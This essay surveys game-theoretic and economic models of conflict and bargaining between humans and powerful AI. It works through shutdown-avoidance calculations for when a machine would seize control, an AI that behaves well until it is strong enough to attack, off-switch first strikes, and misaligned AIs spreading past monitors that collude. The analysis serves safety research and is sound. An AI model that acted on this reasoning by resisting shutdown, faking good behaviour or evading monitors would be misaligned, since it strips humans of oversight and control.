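Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the balance of power to keep moving towards AIs. More data and computing have reliably improved language models, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AIs may improve themselves. Sudden changes are especially dangerous because the weakening side has little time to find allies or build up its strength. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement. This artificial ceiling would provide some of the credibility that a natural one does.

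Humans and a machine could fight over the cap itself. The machine has reasons to improve itself, and humans have reasons to stop it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a little self-improvement shifts some power to the machine. But the table suggests that the two sides can stay at peace after a small shift. If the machine's chance of winning rises only to 75%, humans do better to keep the peace unless the machine takes most of the savings. Powell also describes a later result of Fearon's, in which two sides bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession changes their strength only slightly.

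A cap might therefore work without stopping growth altogether, if it kept each increase in the machine's power small and gave both sides time to adjust. But in Fearon's later model, the weaker side avoids war by making one concession after another, so humans could keep the peace and still end up with very little.

A machine might also accept limits voluntarily. Fearon notes that a rising power can gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this makes its rivals less likely to attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Similarly, a machine could let humans keep control of its electricity supply. Mohseni argues that such arrangements work best if they are set up while people still have leverage, because a stronger machine would demand better terms. The arrangement would also have to keep binding the machine even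 if it could later outwit its enforcers.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the same problem for the United States, which might gain overwhelming power over its rivals by developing advanced AI first. Its promises of restraint would be hardest to make credible if the rivals were sure that it would dominate them and want to abuse its position. If they were less certain, the promises could reassure them enough to prevent an attack. So although uncertainty about a machine's future strength makes it harder to agree on the odds, it may also make humans less eager to strike early.

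### When the scarce resource brings strength

A machine that gets more electricity or chips may also become more powerful, so humans might refuse a request they could easily meet. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Scarcity matters more in disputes like this one, because whoever gets the resource now will have an advantage in every later one.

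This mechanism still requires a large jump in strength. By Powell's formula, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a concession is certain to cause a fight between patient opponents only if it raises one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. One more data centre probably wouldn't raise it that much, but control of the only factory able to make advanced chips might.

Goldstein applies similar reasoning to an off switch. Humans may want one on every powerful machine, but a machine that agreed to it would be weaker in all later negotiations. The switch also gives humans a large advantage if they act first, and a machine that could disable it would have a similar advantage if it acted first. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the machine would win 85% of the time by striking first and 55% of the time if humans struck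 first, it would need at least 85 − 10 = 75 units to hold back, and humans would need at least 45 − 10 = 35. Those demands add up to 110 units, so no division can satisfy both.

Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who can't trust each other not to shoot first. He thinks such a large advantage to striking first is rarely enough to cause a war between states, and usually just leaves less room for a bargain. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in striking first, the advantage became a concern only late in the crisis. An off switch might be a more extreme case, because it could end the conflict in seconds.

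### Limits that both sides can recognise

Once a war starts, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side's payoff is 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

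The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents often settle on limits by using focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each expects the other to notice. Examples include a shoreline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Such limits work best when they apply to both sides, as when two countries spare each other's cities.

If AIs spared human cities and civilians, humans might have no AI cities or civilians to spare in return. AI data centres might be inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people. Biological weapons would harm humans but not AIs. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, or keeping military AIs clearly separate from civilian ones. Another suggestion, based on an idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, is for humans to publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster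 they would destroy if AIs attacked that city.

Fearon doubts that a small number of states would have much trouble coordinating in this way, because they can talk to each other. A machine and a few governments could also agree explicitly on which places to spare, though they might not believe each other.

A lack of focal points, Goldstein's third cause, better explains why a war between humans and AIs would escalate than why it would start. It could even make war less likely, because both sides have more reason to avoid fighting if they expect total war. In the energy example, if each side expects to lose 25 units rather than 10 by fighting, the range of divisions both would accept widens, and the machine could receive anything from 45 to 95 units.

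### Fear of the off switch

A machine with all the energy it wanted might still attack humans because they could switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a machine that earns one unit of reward at each step for carrying on with its work. At each step there is also a probability s that humans will shut it down permanently. The machine can avoid this by seizing control, which has a one-time cost C and leaves humans unable to shut it down. As in the formula for an agent's power, the number γ (the discount factor) sets how much later rewards count. The two choices are worth

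continuing = 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

seizing control = γ/(1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, continuing is worth about 50 rewards, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the rewards the machine gives up to do it. The machine therefore seizes control if it has to give up fewer than about 49 rewards. A less patient machine has less to gain. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up at most 3.7 rewards, and with γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, it wouldn't seize control even if it had to give up nothing.

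Nothing in this model is scarce. The machine earns the same reward at each step no matter how much energy humans use, and its only reason to fight is that humans might turn it off. Saklakov uses the theorem by Turner and colleagues to argue that nearly all machines without a built-in objection to harming people would share this motive.

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability q, and failure means immediate shutdown, it is worth only 99q − C. It is then better than continuing only if

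q > (50.25 + C)/99

Even if fighting uses up no rewards, the machine must therefore win more than about 51% of the time for fighting to be the better choice. If fighting uses up 20 rewards, it must win more than 71% of the time. A machine that expects to lose more often than it wins would do better to keep working and accept the risk of shutdown.

The threshold depends heavily on how humans treat the machine. If the risk of shutdown is 0.1% per step, continuing is worth 91 rewards, and the machine needs a 92% chance of success to have a reason to seize control. Raising the risk to 10% reduces the value of continuing to 9 rewards and the threshold to 9%. Shortage can also lower the threshold. If humans ration the machine's electricity so that it earns half a reward per step, and the risk of shutdown is again 1%, continuing is worth about 25 rewards. The machine then has a reason to seize control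 if its chance of success is above roughly 25%.

Saklakov also assumes that waiting doesn't improve the machine's chances, so it either acts at once or never acts. But a growing machine could also wait until it is stronger. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success now and will have a 90% chance in ten steps. If the attempt itself loses no reward, acting now is worth 40 rewards, never acting is worth 50, and waiting ten steps before acting is worth 82. The machine would behave well for ten steps and then try to seize control from its owners. This is the problem of shifting power from the machine's side, and it makes a growing machine's good behaviour weak evidence of what it will do later. If a ceiling kept its chance of success below 51%, it would have no reason to attack now or later.

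Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the machine would lose nothing by seizing control, because humans would see the danger and shut it down first. In this model, though, humans can only trust the machine or try to shut it down. Fearon's reasoning suggests that they could also offer it something, such as a lower risk of shutdown. If they cut that risk from 1% to 0.1% per step, even a machine certain to win would stay peaceful as long as seizing control meant losing more than about 8 rewards. But the machine would also have to trust humans, who could go back on their word as long as they kept the off switch. If they gave it up, they couldn't stop a machine that turned out to be dangerous.

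Saklakov's aligned machines never seize control, but this is built into the model, which gives them an enormous penalty for harming humans. The model shows why alignment would help, but not how to achieve it.

### Machines too strong to need a bargain

Goldstein deliberately leaves out machines that are vastly stronger than humans. People who step on an anthill don't bargain with the ants, because the ants can do almost nothing to them. As one side becomes stronger, it loses less by fighting or refusing to bargain.

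In the energy example, suppose the machine has a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose only 0.1 units in a war. It won't accept less than 99.8 units, so humans can get at most 0.2. Humans can expect to lose more than they gain by fighting, so they would do better to accept even an offer of nothing. A range of peaceful divisions still exists, but it no longer guarantees humans a share. If the 100 units were the Sun's whole output, 0.2 units would be millions of times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and humans could live very well on that, but they would have no way to insist on it.

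In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a machine this strong might hold back for selfish reasons. In the model, the machine cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. If it takes everything, they have less reason to produce more. Suppose it can take either 100 units of zinc this year and 10 in each later year, or 40 units every year. It will choose the steady 40 if it values a unit next year at more than two-thirds of a unit this year. Thompson compares the machine to a ruler who taxes people instead of robbing them.

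According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the machine, they can't escape to the territory of a rival machine that would take less, and the machine cares little about the future. Even a machine with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc in advance, because people could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves.

Patience has opposite effects in Thompson's and Saklakov's models. In Saklakov's, a patient machine seizes control because it has a long future to protect from shutdown. In Thompson's, the machine is already safe from shutdown, and patience leads it to spare people because they will go on producing zinc. A very patient machine might therefore be more likely to overthrow humans but less likely to ruin them afterwards. Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a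 powerful one more destructive.

Thompson's result also depends on people producing something that the machine can't get more easily without them. If it could take over their land and energy and make 50 units of zinc a year by itself, it would do so no matter how patient it was. Thompson replies that the machine might leave mining to people because its own time is too valuable. But that protects people only while they produce more zinc than the machine could make with the same land and energy.

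## Trade, dependence and displacement without violence

Thompson's powerful machine spares people because they produce zinc for it. Many hopes for a peaceful future with AI rest on the same idea, that humans and machines will need each other and so neither will gain by ruining the other. Stock (2026) gives a popular version in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*. People already build power stations, make chips and mine rare earths for AI, and they work cheaply, so Stock doubts that a superintelligence would want to get rid of them. But this protects people only as long as nothing else can do the work for less.

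### Why a better worker hires a worse one

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day do every job better than any human, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. His argument relies on comparative advantage, which depends on how much a worker gives up by doing one job instead of another.

In Smith's example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor provides $200. The computing that runs the AI doctor could instead do $2,000 of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the little the human could earn elsewhere. So it makes sense to hire the human, even though the AI is five times better at the job. Smith argues that more computing wouldn't change this,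 because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it.

Comparative advantage shows that someone can gain by hiring people, but *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Smith cites an economic model in which wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only humans could do. Mohseni cites a related result, that once machines can do everything, wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If that computing costs $2 a day, no employer has a reason to pay more than $2 a day. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects more generally that comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions, which fail when conditions change too much.

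### When the shortage is energy

Smith identifies the most important assumption here, which is that AI is limited by a shortage of computing rather than energy. Human workers don't need computing, so a shortage of it gives the owners of AI a reason to hire people. But humans and AI both need energy. If people could easily turn more energy into more AI, Smith writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to do so.

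Suppose a worker produces $200 of value a day and needs 50 kilowatt-hours of energy a day for food, heating and transport. If AI can earn $1 from a kilowatt-hour, its owners will pay up to $1 for it, and the worker's energy costs at most $50 a day. If better AI can earn $10 from the same kilowatt-hour, the worker's energy could cost $500 a day, far more than the worker produces.

Markets have already deprived people of water and food without violence. Smith mentions that large farms take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and that growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Buyers far away could pay more for the crops than the people who went hungry.

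Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit on AI. The cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips harder to produce. Smith also expects governments to tax AI's owners or limit AI's energy use rather than let people starve. In a 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith recommends laws to keep data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

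In the argument from scarcity, a ceiling on the machine's growth makes it compete with humans. Smith argues that this depends on the kind of ceiling, because a machine short of chips has a reason to hire people, but one short of energy has a reason to outbid them for it. A legal cap on data centres, another kind of ceiling, would protect people by keeping some energy from the machines.

### Making trade worth more than attack

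Comparative advantage gives a machine a reason to trade only if it can keep what it earns. Under present law, an AI is the property of its developer, who can take its earnings or delete it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs of roughly human ability the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can.

They begin with a game in which humans and an AI each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would do better if neither did. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it and destroyed the other, no court would be left to punish the winner.

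Courts can enforce small contracts, however. A company might give an AI some computing time for a vaccine, and if either side failed to deliver, the other could sue. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade brings each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This calculation counts distant gains in full. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but it can also make trade worth less than attack, however long the trading lasts. If the machine values each trade at 99.9% of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 units. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the machine must value each trade at over 99.94% of the one before. At 1,000 trades a year, this requires valuing next year's gains at only 55% of this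 year's, compared with 94% at 100 trades a year.

Salib and Goldstein also assume that a machine that attacks late ends up with only 5,000 units, as if it lost everything it had already earned. If it could keep those earnings, only future trades would matter to its decision. A machine that had made a million trades but expected just 1,000 more would gain 5,000 units by attacking and 3,000 by trading. The proposal therefore protects people only while the machine expects to need them for a long time.

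Even then, each side has to trust the other. Suppose all future trade is worth 6,000 units to each side. If the machine expects humans to attack, it does better to attack too, since it would otherwise get nothing. Trading is better only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to trade too. If future trade is worth 10,000 units, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would help by showing that humans intended to trade.

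They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could expect to keep needing one another, so the studies don't show what happens when one side will soon be able to manage without the other.

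Property could also make a machine strong enough to stop trading. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let it keep its rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. They would not give it a right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. They accept that their proposal fails for a machine so powerful that it risks nothing by attacking humans and gains nothing from their work.

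They make the same exception for energy as Smith does. A machine short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply, because keeping human workers alive would use energy it needed. They suggest that a very capable machine might instead invent fusion reactors and then run short of chips, which would make human workers useful again. But with cheap fusion, the machine could reach the limits on waste heat sooner, and hiring people to maintain servers wouldn't stop the planet from heating up.

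### Losing without a fight

A machine economy could also take resources away from people without any machine planning to. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Salvador Pueyo imagines that people know how to give AI the goals they choose, but governments put almost no limits on how firms compete. A firm can reinvest the income left after it pays its workers, investors and taxes and replaces worn-out equipment. Firms that pay out less can therefore grow faster, and in time they come to dominate the economy.

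Suppose two firms start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays half its profits to its owners and grows by 5%. After 50 years, the first firm is about ten times as large as the second.

In Pueyo's scenario, this process drives wages down to the minimum workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines do the work for less. It also drives payments to investors towards zero, because firms that no human owns can outgrow the rest, so rich people lose their incomes too. Firms buy mainly from other firms, and the economy can keep growing with hardly any human customers.

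Meanwhile, the price of food and other essentials rises because firms want the same limited resources for other uses. Pueyo treats energy as the main limit, since advanced technology could use it to recover or replace most other scarce materials. A tiny share of an enormous economy might then buy very little. Whether humans could live well on less than 1% of the world's income, as Barnett pictures, therefore depends on the price of food and energy.

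Pueyo allows that people might keep some simple jobs. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, while machines use metals that are becoming scarcer, so people could be cheaper to employ. But a worker on subsistence wages would gain little from this.

The scenario assumes away most of the things that protect people. Real governments tax firms and set minimum wages, and real investors don't usually put money into a firm that will never pay them. The scenario is therefore better evidence about what unchecked competition would select for than about what will happen. But the mechanism it describes doesn't require a hostile machine, or even a self-aware one.

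Smith expects governments to step in before people starve. Mohseni summarises an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that gives a reason to doubt this. States, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. A government that treats people badly may lose the workers, soldiers and taxpayers it needs. If machines can do the work, fight the wars and generate the revenue, the government no longer has this reason to treat people well. Mohseni points to a similar pattern among existing states, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on taxing them.

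This process could be gradual and entirely legal. It is not inevitable, though, because institutions also serve people for reasons other than their work. Many countries support pensioners, for example. But pensioners can vote, and governments still need their children to work, so their security doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

### How long exchange can protect people

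Mohseni uses a bargaining model to ask when humans would be at least as well off as they were before AI. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans receive a share x, their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, humans need only 20% of the resources to be as well off as before.

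The AI's independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI with an independence of 0.7 could take all the resources, work alone and produce 70% of what it could produce from them with human help. If it cares nothing for humans, it will give them at most 30% of the resources in return for their help, because a larger share would leave it worse off than working alone.

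| AI's independence | Largest share it would trade for human help | Human welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 145% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 123% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Exchange can therefore make humans better off than before AI only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. This assumes that humans can keep working on a share of 0.2 or less. The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit, because an AI a thousand times as capable gains a thousand times as much from human help but also produces a thousand times as much by itself.

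Humans can fall below this standard and still survive. The model measures whether they are worse off than before AI, while the argument from scarcity is about survival. Mohseni also assumes without proof that independence will rise with capability, but new jobs that only humans can do might keep appearing.

Even a very dependent AI might give humans much less than the table allows. Suppose it can't produce anything without them but has nearly all the bargaining power, and humans would lose half their former welfare if the two sides failed to agree. It could then offer them a share of about 0.08, as long as they could keep working on that little. This would leave them half as well off as before AI, so they would gain nothing by refusing.

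Failed bargaining can hurt humans even if nobody fights. Humans have less to fall back on if an AI outbids them for land and energy, or if their society depends on AI. Stock imagines a superintelligence that spends a century taking over transport, factories and power grids, then gets rid of people by switching itself off. Such an AI might get almost anything it wanted just by threatening to stop work.

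Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values for the model. Without alignment, a division that would leave both sides better off existed in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Competition among AIs for human help can raise the human share, but only to the limits in the table. Competition among humans lowers it, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Bargaining power then belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

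In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for humans, these people stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs a well-aligned AI to be better off when its independence is 0.5. But the example also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose. Without those assumptions, they wouldn't need any alignment at 0.5 either.

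Humans might also bargain by threatening to damage the AI. If it is fully independent and doesn't care about them, they can secure a 20% share only if they could destroy more than 20% of its potential output. If it could produce 100 units, being able to destroy 30 would be enough. If the AI became ten times as capable, the same damage would be only 3% of its output. The AI would also be better off without humans in this case, which gives it a reason to remove the threat.

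### How much a machine would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans can't threaten it, they need it to care about them. In Mohseni's model, an AI with alignment α, a number from 0 to 1, tries to maximise

(1 − α) × its own output + α × human welfare

Suppose the machine's capability is 10, so it could produce 10 units of whatever it wants if it used all the resources. To leave humans a 0.2 share of the resources, it has to give up 2 units, and human welfare rises by 0.63. It will do this only if it values a unit of human welfare more than 3.2 times as much as a unit of its own output, which requires an alignment of at least 0.76.

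At a capability of 1,000, the AI gives up 200 units of output for the same gain in human welfare, so the minimum alignment required rises to 0.997. Mohseni warns that such numbers depend on the units used to measure output and welfare. Whatever the units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that the AI's goal is insatiable and its use for resources grows faster than humans' use for them.

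The result would be much weaker if the value the AI gets from resources didn't grow with its capability. With its maximum output fixed at 1 unit, the minimum alignment would stay at 0.24 however capable the AI became. If it could fully achieve its goal with less than 80% of the resources, it would lose nothing by leaving humans the rest, and the slightest concern for them would be enough to make it do so.

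The result also weakens if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability. Suppose human productivity, s, rises from 5 to 500 while capability rises from 10 to 1,000. Humans then need a share of only 0.002, the AI still gives up 2 units of output, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. Mohseni doubts this could continue indefinitely, because there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need.

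An AI may also care about something that only resembles human welfare. Suppose it has an alignment of 0.8, but half of the welfare measure it learned in training stays the same no matter how people are doing. It would then bargain like an AI with an alignment of 0.67, which is not enough even at a capability of 10.

People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. Suppose they care equally about comfort and control, and the AI already has nearly everything it wants. If there is a 10% chance that people will use their control to change the AI, it needs an alignment of about 0.17 to let them keep that control. At 50%, it needs 0.5. So effective oversight takes more alignment to maintain than weak oversight, even when the AI's goal is satiable.

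Moderate alignment can make the transition to independent AI harder. In another of Mohseni's examples, humans can stop AI from becoming more capable if they expect worse terms later. This is the problem of shifting power that Fearon described. Humans stop the AI in 65% of the cases Mohseni considers when it has no alignment, and in 86% when its alignment is 0.8, because the higher alignment gives them a better deal to protect. Whenever they stop it, both sides could have gained by continuing if the AI had been able to promise fair terms. At an alignment of 0.998 or more, humans never stop it.

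### Selection among machines

One well-aligned AI wouldn't be enough if less aligned ones spread faster. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection among AIs would favour selfish ones. Companies copy the systems that earn them the most, and an AI that quietly breaks rules to win business may earn more than an honest one. Over many rounds of copying, selfish behaviour could spread even if nobody designed it.

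Tracy and Laurin (2015), in *Will Thinking Machines Think About Themselves?*, describe a similar process among machines that control their own electricity and internet access. The survivors would be machines with goals of their own, such as becoming more efficient. They would compete for limited resources, and those that formed alliances would do best. Tracy and Laurin hope that self-awareness might also lead machines to feel empathy for people. But machines that could read one another's code might cooperate much more easily with each other than with humans.

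The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication instead. Farmers breed from their calmest cattle, and developers keep the AIs that do as they are told. On this view, selection makes AI more obedient because people decide which systems get copied. This is a good reply to Hendrycks as long as people make that decision and can tell which systems are obedient. A farmer can usually see that a bull is dangerous, but an AI may be able to hide that it is dangerous.

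Mohseni's model covers both possibilities. Suppose aligned AIs give a fifth of their resources to humans, misaligned ones give nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30% of their resources, a misaligned AI keeps 85% on average, while an aligned one keeps 80%. If both kinds reinvested everything they kept, misaligned AIs would grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 76 rounds.

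To prevent this, the average penalty has to be larger than the share aligned AIs give to humans. If the monitors took 50% of the resources of each misaligned AI they caught, the average penalty would be 25%, and misaligned AIs would die out. Developers could also penalize a misaligned AI by retiring it, and customers could do so by leaving it.

AIs may do the monitoring themselves, and misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned AIs. With the same 50% penalty, misaligned AIs would then die out only if they made up less than 20% of the population. Above that level, so few monitors would be reliable that misaligned AIs would take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

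Aligned AIs also have a reason to leave the giving to others. If several AIs care about humans, a gift from any one of them serves the goals of all, and an AI that gives less can grow faster. Mohseni shows that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until people are only as well off as they were before AI, or worse off. Property rights could speed up this selection for AIs that give less, because an AI that owns its earnings can invest them in its own growth. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely, and that restriction would slow the selection down.

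### Mitochondria and horses

Nature has some hopeful cases of a weak partner surviving beside a strong one. Salib and Goldstein mention small cleaner fish that safely swim into a predator's mouth to feed on debris around its teeth. The predator can't clean its own teeth, so it benefits from letting the fish live. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years.

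Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which gives the host cell control. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The age of a partnership is therefore weak evidence that it will survive once a substitute is available.

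Mitochondria also have a protection that humans would lack. They usually pass to the next generation only if their host reproduces, so what is good for the host is mostly good for them. An AI can copy itself whether or not people have children.

Horses are a closer comparison because a new machine replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Horses could still pull things, and Smith notes that their food had become cheaper. But they also used city land and their keepers' time, which had both become more valuable for other purposes. Comparative advantage didn't save the horses because keeping them took resources that their owners could use better elsewhere.

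Humans have more bargaining power than horses had when tractors replaced them, because humans own property, vote and can decide whether to build the machines that would replace them. Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from their property after machines take over their work, as retired people do now. Mohseni replies that this depends on who enforces the law once humans have no other leverage. If AIs enforce it, people's property is safe only as long as those AIs want to protect it.

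Americans still keep millions of horses, mostly because they enjoy riding them, racing them and having their company. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might similarly prefer people for certain tasks. Some of these horses live very well, but their owners decide how many there will be.
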